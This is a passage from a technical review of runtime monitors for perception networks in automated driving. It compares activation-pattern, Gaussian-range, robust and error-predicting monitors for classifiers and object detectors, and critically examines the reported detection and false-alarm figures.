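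Using two bits per neuron doubles the number of variables in the BDD. If the practical limit is about 200 variables, the monitor can cover only about 100 neurons. Cheng and colleagues also point out in the tutorial that the Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two intervals are. Moving from 01 to the neighbouring interval 10 changes two bits, while jumping from 00 over an interval to 10 changes only one. An engineer can therefore no longer enlarge the comfort zone by simply allowing one bit to flip.

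### Ranges that tolerate violations

A single strange training image can ruin a box. If one of 60,000 images drives a neuron to 100 and all others stay below 5, the range extends to 100. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, instead compute each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ for every class and use the range

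[μ − kσ, μ + kσ]

with *k* = 2. If the values follow a Gaussian bell curve, about 95% of them fall inside.

If the monitor warned at every violation, it would constantly warn on ordinary images. With 80 neurons, an average of four fall outside their ranges on each ordinary image, and if the neurons were independent, only about 2% of ordinary images would cause no violations. The method therefore warns only when too few neurons are inside their ranges. The tutorial's version warns when the number of violations exceeds a constant α.

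The tolerance removes the box's guarantee that no training image triggers a warning. It also does not solve the problem of combinations. For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), both neurons have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both ranges are [−0.5, 1.5] and (0, 1) causes no violation.

Even so, this simple method mostly matched or outperformed clustered boxes in the comparisons by Hashemi and colleagues. They repeated the set-up of Henzinger and colleagues on the same four data sets, with the omitted classes as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For each experiment, they chose the voting threshold to give a similar rate of false alarms to the boxes, and then compared how many OOD images each method detected. The Gaussian ranges were clearly better on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The results suggest that unfamiliar images in these data sets tend to change the values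 of many neurons slightly, which a count of out-of-range neurons can detect, and that unusual combinations of ordinary values matter less than one might expect from the square with two points. This may not hold for images from the road.

On digits, the researchers also varied the monitored layers of an eight-layer network. The last column is the share of warnings that were false, which is how they define their false-alarm rate:

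| Monitored layers | OOD images detected | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alone | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 6 alone | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| 7 alone | 73.0% | 5.4% |
| 8 alone | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 7 and 8 | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

Monitoring later layers works better, which supports the working assumption that they hold the more useful features. Each additional layer helps less, and going from three layers to four raises the detection rate by only half a percentage point while making the warnings noticeably less reliable. The monitor still misses one OOD digit in five. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the occasional low detection rates and high false-alarm rates of both methods are a problem for industrial use.

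The tutorial criticizes the assumption that neuron values follow a bell curve. Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of twelve randomly chosen neurons and found that some matched it well and others didn't. Chebyshev's inequality avoids this assumption, since it guarantees that for any distribution with a finite variance, at least 1 − 1/k² of the values lie within *k* standard deviations of the mean. For *k* = 2 this guarantees only 75%, compared with about 95% for a bell curve. Guaranteeing 95% for any distribution requires *k* = 4.5, which makes the ranges more than twice as wide. *RangeAD* (2026) instead sets the ends of each range at quantiles of the training values, such as the 1% quantile, so that a few extreme values don't determine them. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the Gaussian ranges with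 the earlier box approach.

### Allowing for small changes in the image

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng reports that activation monitors gave too many false alarms when he tried them on a physical race track in a laboratory. He considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving. The light changes slightly over a day, and the training images contain only some of these variations. Enlarging the monitor with validation images did not help enough.

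His remedy uses interval propagation, a technique from formal verification, to build the monitor. The engineer picks a layer, or the image itself, and a limit Δ on how much each value there may change. For every training image, the program computes bounds on each monitored neuron's value that hold for all changes up to Δ. The monitor stores these bounds instead of the single value.

Suppose a monitored neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and a training image gives x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2. The ordinary monitor records 0.3. If x1 and x2 can each vary by up to Δ = 0.1 in either direction, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, so the neuron's value lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A robust box monitor extends the neuron's range to include this interval. The final range runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound over all training images.

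For an on-off monitor, the bit is 1 if the entire interval is above the threshold and 0 if none of it is. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the monitor accepts either value. With a threshold of zero, the intervals [2, 4], [−0.2, 0.4] and [−1, −0.5] give the patterns 110 and 100. The BDD omits the test on the second neuron, so storing both patterns takes little memory. Enlarging the set of accepted patterns this way is more sensible than using Hamming distance, which would also accept a pattern with the first neuron off, although no small change could switch it off.

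The paper proves that a robust monitor never warns about an input that lies within Δ of a training input at the chosen layer, meaning that every value at that layer differs by at most Δ. This holds because the bounds are sound, so they contain the neuron values of every input within Δ of the training input, and the monitor contains the bounds.

The lemma limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about detection. Interval bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer, so if a monitor allows for pixel changes and watches a late layer, its ranges may be so wide that almost no input violates them. The engineer can keep the bounds tighter by introducing the changes at a later layer, but "close" then refers to neuron values rather than pixels, and it is harder to tell which lighting changes it covers.

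On the race track, the network computed waypoints for the vehicle from camera images. A false alarm was a warning while the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD) and nothing strange was happening. The best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of such images, and the robust monitor gave them on 0.125%, a reduction of 80%. At ten images a second, the robust monitor would give a false alarm every 80 seconds on average, instead of every 16.

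Cheng also created situations that were missing from the training data: darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. According to the paper, the share of these that the monitor detected stayed "roughly the same", but it gives no detection rate for either monitor. Those rates matter because enlarging a monitor reduces false alarms but can also make it miss more of these situations. The paper itself mentions monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever warned. It also doesn't compare the robust monitor with a plain one whose margin δ has been widened until its false-alarm rate is 0.125% too, so one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the formal bounds.

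### A proof that starts at a late layer

The box is also used in assume-guarantee verification, the purpose for which Cheng, Huang and colleagues devised it. This method assumes that the values at a late layer *l* lie inside the box and proves a property of the remaining layers, so the verifier can skip the early ones. The monitor then checks the assumption while the car is driving.

In the tutorial's notation, the verifier has to answer this question:

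Is there a vector v with m_i ≤ v_i ≤ M_i for every neuron i, such that f^L( … f^{l+1}(v) ) is a forbidden output?

The inputs of this verification problem are the neurons of one late layer, perhaps a hundred numbers, and the network to analyse is only a few layers deep. Replacing the box with sound bounds computed from all possible pixel values would remove the need for a monitor, but those bounds also allow for images that no camera would ever take. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report that verification with these bounds always produced counterexamples such as images without any texture, which experts dismissed.

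A statement such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left" also has a condition on the image. To express it without constraints on pixels, they train a small additional network *h* on the values of layer *l*. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right, and *h* learns to output 1 for those that do. The verifier then looks for a vector *v* in the box for which h(v) = 1 and the output is forbidden. The complete argument has three premises:

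1. No vector in the box with h(v) = 1 leads to a forbidden output. The verifier proves this before the car drives.
2. The current image's values at layer *l* lie in the box. The monitor checks this for every image.
3. If the current image shows a right-hand bend, then *h* outputs 1 for it.

Therefore, if the image shows a right-hand bend, the network's output is not forbidden. When the monitor warns, the second premise fails and the proof does not apply to that image, although the output may still be fine.

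The weakness of boxes matters even more in verification than in monitoring. Suppose that the remaining layers compute the steering output v1 − v2, and that any output above 0.5 is a forbidden swerve to the left. The training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. But the box also contains (1, 0), which gives 1, so the verifier finds a counterexample whose neuron values never occurred together in the training data.

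Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that storing only the lowest and highest neuron values of a real network was commonly not enough for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. In the small example, this difference is zero for both training points, so adding it as a limit forces the steering output to be zero and the proof succeeds. A layer of 84 neurons needs only 83 additional ranges, while a full octagon would need nearly 14,000 limits, and a graphics processor can compute the differences quickly enough for the monitor to check them too. However, the order of neurons in a layer is often arbitrary, so the method keeps some relations and loses others arbitrarily.

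### When the early layers encode an image wrongly

The proof covers the vectors at layer *l* but not the early layers that compute them from an image. Suppose a wet road bends sharply to the right, but reflections cause the early layers to produce values typical of a straight road. These values lie inside the box, so the monitor doesn't warn. The additional network *h* receives the same values and outputs 0. The car may then follow an output that the proof was supposed to exclude for right-hand bends. The first two premises still hold, but the third has failed, and nothing in the car checks it.

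This gap doesn't arise for a property without a condition on the image. If the verifier proves that no vector in the box produces a steering angle above 30 degrees, the limit also holds for wrongly encoded images, as long as their values are in the box. But such a proof gives little information about whether the steering suits the road.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues first assume that *h* is right about every possible image, then consider what happens when it is wrong. If *h* outputs 1 for a straight road, the proof merely covers an unnecessary image, but if it outputs 0 for a right-hand bend, the proof misses an image it should have covered. They call the probability of this second error γ (here *p*, since γ already stands for the Hamming distance) and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − *p*, provided the network's outputs were safe on all the data used to train *h*.

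This figure can be misleadingly high, because *p* is a share of all images, not just those showing right-hand bends. If 2% of images show a sharp right-hand bend and *h* misses a tenth of them, *p* is 0.2% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.8%. Among the images of bends, the only ones where the property matters, it covers 90%. The engineer also has to estimate *p* from labelled images, so the argument still depends on how well those images represent the road, a dependence that formal proof was supposed to reduce.

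### A waypoint network from Audi

The researchers applied the method to a network from Audi that is a standby for the main perception system. It is a direct perception network, which computes the next point to drive to and the car's orientation there directly from the image, without listing cars and lane markings. The data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway, with varying weather and lanes. The late layers were simple enough that the researchers could translate the problem into an integer program and solve it exactly.

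They proved that, as long as the monitor doesn't warn, the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect this is mainly because of a limitation of the network itself. The second property is more useful, since a car that drives straight on in a bend also leaves its lane, and one would expect a mediocre network to make that mistake much more readily than to swerve in the opposite direction.

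For some conditions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues didn't get as far as a proof. When they trained *h* to recognise whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, it did hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the network reducing a large image to a few numbers and discarding whatever it doesn't need for them, so that the information is gone by a late layer. If the late layers contain no trace of the car in the next lane, the suggested waypoint can't take it into account. The researchers expect that more data or an adversarial attack would produce an actual counterexample.

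Later work has moved the assumption from the inside of the network to its outputs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse the system without its perception network and automatically work out which sequences of network outputs would keep the whole system safe. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption, which rules out no more sequences than necessary, and it can serve as a monitor during operation. They demonstrated the method on an autonomous aeroplane with a complex perception network. It needs neither a box nor a choice of layer, and it gives engineers a requirement for the network derived from the vehicle's safety rather than from the values the training data produced.

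## Monitoring object detectors on driving data

A classifier gives one answer per image, so a monitor can compare one activation pattern with the comfort zone of one class. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so there is no single predicted class whose comfort zone the monitor can check. If a street scene contains twenty cars and pedestrians and the detector is wrong about only one, the activations for the whole image still look largely familiar.

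Most layers of a detector output feature maps, which keep the layout of the image, so a pedestrian at the left edge activates different neurons from the same pedestrian at the right edge. A monitor that stores the value at every position therefore needs training examples of pedestrians across the whole image.

Missed objects are the hardest problem. When a detector overlooks a pedestrian, it outputs no box, so a monitor has no predicted class or confidence score to check.

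Some monitors check each object the detector reports, while others use the activations for the whole frame to predict whether the detector has made an error anywhere in it. A box monitor for detected objects can use the detector's ordinary training data, but a network that predicts errors needs frames in which the detector has failed. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) distinguishes monitors that learn from recorded successes and failures from monitors that need no such examples.

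### Checking each detected object

Cheng and colleagues expected pattern monitoring to extend to grid-based detectors such as YOLO. Each grid cell in these detectors makes its own prediction, so a monitor can treat it like a small classifier.

*BAM* (2024) applies the same idea to Faster R-CNN with box monitors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then computes a list of features for each region and classifies it. The list has the same length regardless of the region's position or size, which avoids the difficulty with maps. For each class, the method encloses the features of the training objects in several boxes. While the car is driving, the monitor warns about a detected object if its features lie outside all the boxes of the predicted class.

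Engineers can use the monitor without retraining or altering the detector. *BAM* criticises earlier methods for requiring network changes and complicated training objectives. With 1,000 features per object, 20 boxes per class and ten objects in view, the monitor needs at most 400,000 comparisons per frame, which is far less computation than running the detector.

The paper tests the method on two sets of driving images, KITTI from Karlsruhe, Germany, and BDD100K from the United States. Its "false positive" is an unknown object that the monitor accepts as known. A false positive rate of 20% would mean that the monitor catches 80% of unknown objects. The rate doesn't measure how often the monitor warns about ordinary cars.

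Those warnings add up in a detector. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects and a frame contains ten of them. If the errors are independent, about 40% of such frames contain at least one false alarm, which is about four every second at ten frames a second. A 5% error rate per object may therefore be far too high for street scenes.

Like the original method, a box monitor for objects guarantees only that when it warns, the object's features lie outside every stored box of its predicted class. It can flag a ghost object or a deer that the detector labels as a pedestrian, but not a deer that the detector misses.

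*Real-time activation pattern monitoring and uncertainty characterisation in image classification* (Wang, Wang and Mihaylova, 2021) compares whole distributions of activation patterns in Faster R-CNN using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The method was tested on handwritten digits and general photographs, so the results don't show how well it works on road scenes.

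### Training a second network to predict errors

A group at the University of Warwick has developed the other design, which it calls introspection. In their first version, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, monitored a camera detector called FCOS:

1. They trained the detector on driving images.
2. They ran it on other labelled images and computed each image's mean average precision (mAP). An image with an mAP below 0.5 counted as an error.
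3. For each image, they recorded the maps from the last layer of the backbone, the part of the detector that computes features before other layers place the boxes.
4. They simplified these maps by setting the lowest values to zero, for example the lowest 75%.
5. They trained a second network, based on the image classifier ResNet18, to predict from the maps whether the image was an error.

The table compares this pruning with unprocessed maps and with an earlier method that reduces each map to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate error images from the rest.

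| Data | Input to the second network | AUROC | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | unprocessed maps | 0.779 | 24% |
| BDD100K | lowest 75% set to zero | 0.810 | 11% |
| BDD100K | summary statistics | 0.795 | 48% |
| KITTI | unprocessed maps | 0.807 | 37% |
| KITTI | lowest 90% set to zero | 0.841 | 49% |
| KITTI | summary statistics | 0.846 | 34% |

Pruning seems to help a lot on BDD100K, but the result depends heavily on how much the engineer removes. With the lowest 85% set to zero, the monitor missed 35% of the errors, more than it did without pruning. On KITTI, pruning raised the AUROC but also the number of missed errors. The KITTI results are less reliable because the data set is small and had only one image with an error for every ten without.

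Yatbaz and colleagues also tried setting all remaining values in an image to the same constant, which leaves little more than an on-off pattern. They dropped the resulting monitor from the evaluation because it put most images into a single class. This was one attempt with one detector, but it suggests that on-off patterns may discard too much information to predict errors in a whole frame.

To train a second network in place of a stored set of patterns, people must label every relevant object in many images, and engineers must run the detector on those images to find its errors. As the detector improves, the second network has fewer errors to learn from, and a new version of the detector may need a new monitor.

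A second network used as a monitor also lacks the one-way guarantee. Its warning means only that its output exceeded a threshold, and it may generalise badly for the same reasons as the detector. If neither network saw snow in training, the monitor may not respond correctly when the detector fails in snow.

In return, the second network is meant to catch wrong predictions, which matters more for safety than recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors on the same basis.

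The definition of an error then matters a great deal. In an image with several vehicles and one pedestrian, mAP can stay high even if the detector misses a few vehicles. The Warwick group therefore changed the label in its later work to count a frame as an error if the detector misses even one object.

This stricter label makes crowded scenes more likely to count as errors. If a detector misses each object independently with 5% probability, a frame with two objects has a 10% chance of containing an error and a frame with twenty has a 64% chance. A monitor could therefore score well merely by flagging busy streets. Comparing it with a baseline that counts the boxes the detector outputs would test for this, but none of the studies of missed objects discussed here uses that baseline.

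### Which layers reveal a missed object

A lidar scan is a sparse cloud of points, and a distant pedestrian may produce only a few of them. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found that far less than 1% of the values in the last layer's maps were nonzero, so pruning would change almost nothing. They also had a reason to look at earlier layers, because they expected those layers' higher resolution to retain more information about small objects.

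The tests used two lidar detectors, PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, a driving dataset with objects labeled in all directions around the car. A second network received one of four inputs: the processed point cloud before it enters the backbone, the feature maps from a middle layer, those from the last layer, or all three averaged down to the same size and combined. A false alarm is a warning on a frame in which the detector missed nothing.

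| Input | KITTI: errors found | KITTI: false alarms | nuScenes: errors found | nuScenes: false alarms | Added time on a processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed point cloud | 75% | 22% | 90% | 21% | 54 ms |
| Middle layer | 75% | 25% | 91% | 21% | 9 ms |
| Last layer | 81% | 37% | 86% | 29% | 5 ms |
| All three combined | 79% | 29% | 86% | 14% | 5 ms |

The earlier inputs had a higher AUROC than the last layer on both data sets: 0.842 for the point cloud against 0.804 on KITTI, and 0.933 for the middle layer against 0.892 on nuScenes. The point cloud takes much longer to process than the other inputs because of its resolution, although a graphics card reduced the added time from 54 to 11 milliseconds. The other inputs took about 2 milliseconds on the same card. These times are measured from when the backbone finishes, so they don't include the detector's own processing.

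The detector may have found some of the "missed" objects but placed their boxes inaccurately. Yatbaz and colleagues count an object as found only if the space shared by the predicted and true boxes is more than 70% of the space they cover together. If both boxes for a pedestrian are 60 centimetres wide, a sideways shift of 11 centimetres is enough for the detection to count as a miss. The monitor therefore learns to predict badly placed boxes as well as objects that the detector overlooked completely.

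For camera detectors, the monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) learns how much weight to give each layer. It averages each feature map in four stages of the detector's backbone, producing one list of numbers per stage. A small attention module then weights and combines these lists to predict whether the frame contains a missed object. An object counts as missed if no predicted box of the same class overlaps it by at least 50% of their combined area.

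Keser and Knoll trained the monitor on errors from images that the detector had not learned from. This matters because a detector usually makes fewer errors on its own training images, and those errors may differ from the ones it makes on the road. They compared the method with monitors that use only the detector's confidence scores or only the last layer:

| Data and detector | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: last layer | AUROC: LFA | Errors missed: last layer | Errors missed: LFA |
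|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases, but its advantage over plain confidence scores was small on BDD100K, the larger and more varied data set. The last layer alone did slightly worse than confidence scores on that data set.

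With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed more than three times as many errors as the last-layer monitor. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors, but their figures suggest it made many. The last-layer monitor had an F1 score of 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors found and the share of warnings that are right. If the score refers to error frames, as is usual, about 96% of the monitor's warnings must have been right. With an AUROC of 0.89, that is possible only if more than half the frames contained an error.

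The benefit of learned attention is also less clear than that of using several layers. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the AUROC was 0.793 with the last layer alone, 0.821 with the lists from all four stages joined, and 0.842 with attention. Attention found 80% of the errors, compared with 73% for the joined lists, but the F1 score was 0.70 for both. By the same arithmetic, 62% of the warnings were right with attention and 68% with the joined lists, so attention found more errors partly by warning more readily.

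In the Faster R-CNN monitors, the stage nearest the image received almost no weight. The second stage received half the weight on KITTI, and the third received two thirds on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suggest that features from later layers are more stable when weather and light vary. Together with the lidar results, these weights support monitoring the middle of a detector, whereas monitors for classifiers usually work best near the output.

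LFA is small enough to run in a car. It has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for monitors based on ResNet18, and Keser and Knoll report that it runs in less than a millisecond.

They also show two false alarms on images where the detector correctly found a bicycle or distant vehicles that were missing from the labels. They take this as a sign that the monitor can identify gaps in perception caused by incomplete labels. But the detector had found those objects, so a warning that it had missed something was still wrong unless the image contained another unlabelled object.

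### Following the activations over several frames

A van may gradually hide a cyclist, and the detector may lose the cyclist only after several frames. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) therefore looks for missed objects in sequences of lidar frames. Processing full activation maps for several frames would take a lot of computation, so *TRIM* reduces each map to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile.

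CenterPoint supplies 128 maps from an early block of the backbone, 256 from a middle block and 256 from the neck, which prepares the features for the final prediction. This gives

5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200

numbers per frame. A small convolutional network receives these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object.

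The five statistics do not record where anything is. In a map of 100 by 100 positions, a response of 5 at one position raises the mean by only 0.0005. It can raise the maximum by up to 5, but not at all if a nearby truck already produces a stronger response.

The researchers tested the monitor on 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 918 contained an error. They considered only road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. They counted an object as missed if no predicted box of the right class had its centre within three metres. This rule is much looser than the overlap rule in the group's 2024 study, and Yatbaz and colleagues found that a stricter distance limit raised the AUROC. The results of the two studies are therefore not comparable, although both used CenterPoint on nuScenes.

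The best version used the early and middle blocks without the neck. Its AUROC was 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with four. At a threshold that detected 95% of the errors, the share of error-free frames with a warning fell from 82% to 76%.

The improvement is small and depends on the choice of layers. With the neck included, using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692 but left the false alarms at 83%. The researchers compared the layer combinations on the test frames, so the figures for the best combination are probably slightly optimistic.

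Other baselines did worse. Measuring how far a frame's statistics are from those of the 50 most similar error-free training frames gave an AUROC of 0.617. Using the detector's highest confidence score gave 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to receive a high score. This explanation also fits the concern that the monitor may partly recognise crowded scenes.

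With 918 errors among 6,019 frames, one can work out what a warning from the best version would be worth at different settings:

| Errors found | Error-free frames with a warning | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Errors occur in 15% of all frames, so a warning at the last setting raises the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%, which is too small an increase to justify braking. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe TRIM as a lightweight signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism by itself.

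They also trained versions with all three sets of maps to predict errors in later frames. The AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. These scores may partly reflect errors that continue from the current frame, since an object that the detector misses now will often still be missing from its output half a second later. The test doesn't separate these from new errors.

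Computing time is not an obstacle. The prediction network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. These figures exclude the time to extract the maps and move the data.

More importantly, neither the TRIM study nor the LFA study tests its monitor under conditions absent from the training data. Such a test is essential for a network that learned from past errors, because the most important errors to predict may come from conditions nobody recorded.

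### Adding features from a pretrained vision model

A monitor can also use features from a network other than the detector, such as a large vision model pretrained on a huge collection of images. Engineers can reuse the features of such models for many tasks. One of these models, DINO, learns without human labels.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, combine DINO with the detector YOLOv8 to predict whether it has missed a person:

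1. The detector processes the image and supplies maps at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO processes the same image and supplies 768 numbers that describe it as a whole.
3. A trained network combines the maps with DINO's description and turns the result into a list *a* of 64 numbers. A second trained network turns DINO's description alone into another list, *b*, also of 64 numbers.
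4. The monitor measures the angle between the two lists as

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and rejects the image if *s* is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 32 degrees.

Training uses images in which annotators have marked every person. The two lists should point in similar directions if YOLOv8 found everyone and in different directions if it missed someone. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that an input unfamiliar to either model should trigger a warning by default, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular. This conclusion doesn't follow, because trained networks need not produce random outputs for unfamiliar images.

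The test used COCO, a collection of general photographs, and COCO-O, which contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the ordinary validation images in which YOLOv8 had detected every person, and used the same threshold for the new domains. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 detected in the images each monitor accepted. ViM measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

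| Monitor | Features | Learned from labelled errors | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| ViM | YOLOv8 | no | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| ViM | DINO | no | 65.2% | 66.6% | 31.7% |
| Small networks | DINO | yes | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | both | yes | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

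For ordinary photographs, the share of people missed in accepted images falls from 35.7% to 15.5%. These figures exclude people in rejected images, so a monitor can improve its result by rejecting difficult images. Doing so is useful if the car has another way to handle those images, but the detector doesn't find any more people.

The benefit is much smaller under changed conditions. In the accepted images, YOLOv8 misses 29% of the people in bad weather and 88% in pictures of tattoos. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of about 85% on both ordinary images and new domains, but its results show an average of 34.2% on the new domains. On sketches and handmade objects, some methods that use no labelled errors did better. The weather result is the most relevant to driving, although it comes from general photographs rather than a car's camera.

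The comparison also shows that DINO's features cannot replace the detector's own. With ViM, YOLOv8's features did slightly better than DINO's on both ordinary photographs and the new domains. DINO alone did little better when the monitor learned from labelled errors, and in bad weather it did worse than having no monitor. This makes sense because DINO's features can indicate that a scene is difficult, but not how this particular detector processed it.

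Combining YOLOv8 and DINO features works far better than using DINO features alone, and even a simpler network given both reached 83.7% on ordinary photographs. But Zimmermann and colleagues don't report results for a monitor trained on labelled errors using only YOLOv8 features, so it's unclear how much DINO contributes to the improvement.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests that pretrained models can recognise unfamiliar road images, but that how well they do so depends on the model. It reports five sets of results for each model. On the main detection score, where 1 is perfect, the larger version of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, scored 0.86 to 0.99. DINO scored 0.87 to 0.95 with a transformer backbone, but only 0.54 to 0.69 with the older ResNet-50 backbone. Newer and larger models did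 not always score higher. The smallest DINOv2 model scored 0.69 to 0.79, and the largest scored 0.60 to 0.72.

In the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, replacing DINO with DINOv2 or either of two other pretrained models changed the result on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point. This may be because their monitor learns from labelled errors which features to use, and can also draw on the detector's features.

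Running a second large model takes time. Zimmermann and colleagues expect the overhead to be significant but did not measure it, and they suggest checking only some of the frames. If a camera delivers ten frames a second and the monitor checks every fifth, a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres between checks. Monitors that reuse the detector's activations avoid this overhead because the detector computes them anyway.

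## What a warning and a silent monitor tell

A box monitor warns about neuron values that never occurred in training, while the monitors from Warwick warn when a second network predicts a missed object. Three separate questions lie behind such warnings. Is the car outside its operational design domain (ODD)? Is the input unlike the training data? Is the network's answer wrong? Studies often merge them, but the answers can differ for the same frame. Take a car that should work on European roads in any weather except snow:

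| Scene | Inside the ODD | Like the training data | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a sunny crossing, whom the detector misses | yes | yes | wrong |
| Rare European sign, which the network reads correctly | yes | no | right |
| Rare European sign, which the network misreads | yes | no | wrong |
| Chinese sign, which the network takes for a European one | no | no | wrong |
| Light snow, which the training data happened to include | no | yes | right |

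The missed pedestrian is the hardest case, because neither the weather nor the familiar look of the scene gives any reason for a warning. The case in the last row does happen. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defined conditions for a landing aid and found that only 64% of the images in a training set of runway images met them.

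*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, also uses traffic signs to separate the causes. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare sign may appear in too few training images. A network can also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The review counts all three as out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so its use of the term includes failures of learning as well as gaps in the data.

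Studies also define "out-of-model-scope" differently. Guérin and colleagues use it for any input on which the network is wrong. Dario and colleagues apply it to every monitor that reads the network's internal values or outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope if the network's internal values lack the features on which its final part relies. A reader therefore has to check what each study counted as a correct warning before comparing figures across studies.

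### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD data sets and two networks to show why researchers should judge monitors against the network's errors. The detector used the test labels to reject every foreign image and accept every familiar one. When the foreign images showed unknown classes, the network was wrong on all of them by definition. The detector still usually let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified familiar images. It did worse when the foreign images were blurred, brightened or adversarial versions of familiar ones.

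The share of errors that a detector catches depends on the mix of images, and it would be lower on the road, where foreign images are rarer. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images, and every foreign image counts as an error. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of foreign images catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of 10,000 images are foreign, it catches 100 of 694, or 14%.

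Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say at what point images become out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data. When they brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but no step marks the point at which the images became OOD.

Three of the four researchers again used wrong answers as the standard in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold. But detecting unfamiliar inputs can still be useful. At the first brightening step, a monitor that warned about every image would be wrong four times out of five by Guérin and colleagues' count, yet an engineer might still want the car to slow down because the network's error rate has more than tripled. Engineers also need labelled images from a given condition to measure how well a monitor catches errors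 in it. The same three researchers later co-wrote the landing study with Dario, and that study uses OOD monitors alongside others.

### Rare errors and false warnings

Whichever question a study asks, it can sort every frame by whether there was a problem and whether the monitor warned. If the problem is a wrong answer, the usual measures are:

- Detection rate: the share of wrong answers that trigger a warning.
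- False-alarm rate: the share of right answers that trigger a warning.
- Precision: the share of warnings that come with a wrong answer.
- AUROC, as before, but with wrong and right answers in place of foreign and familiar images.

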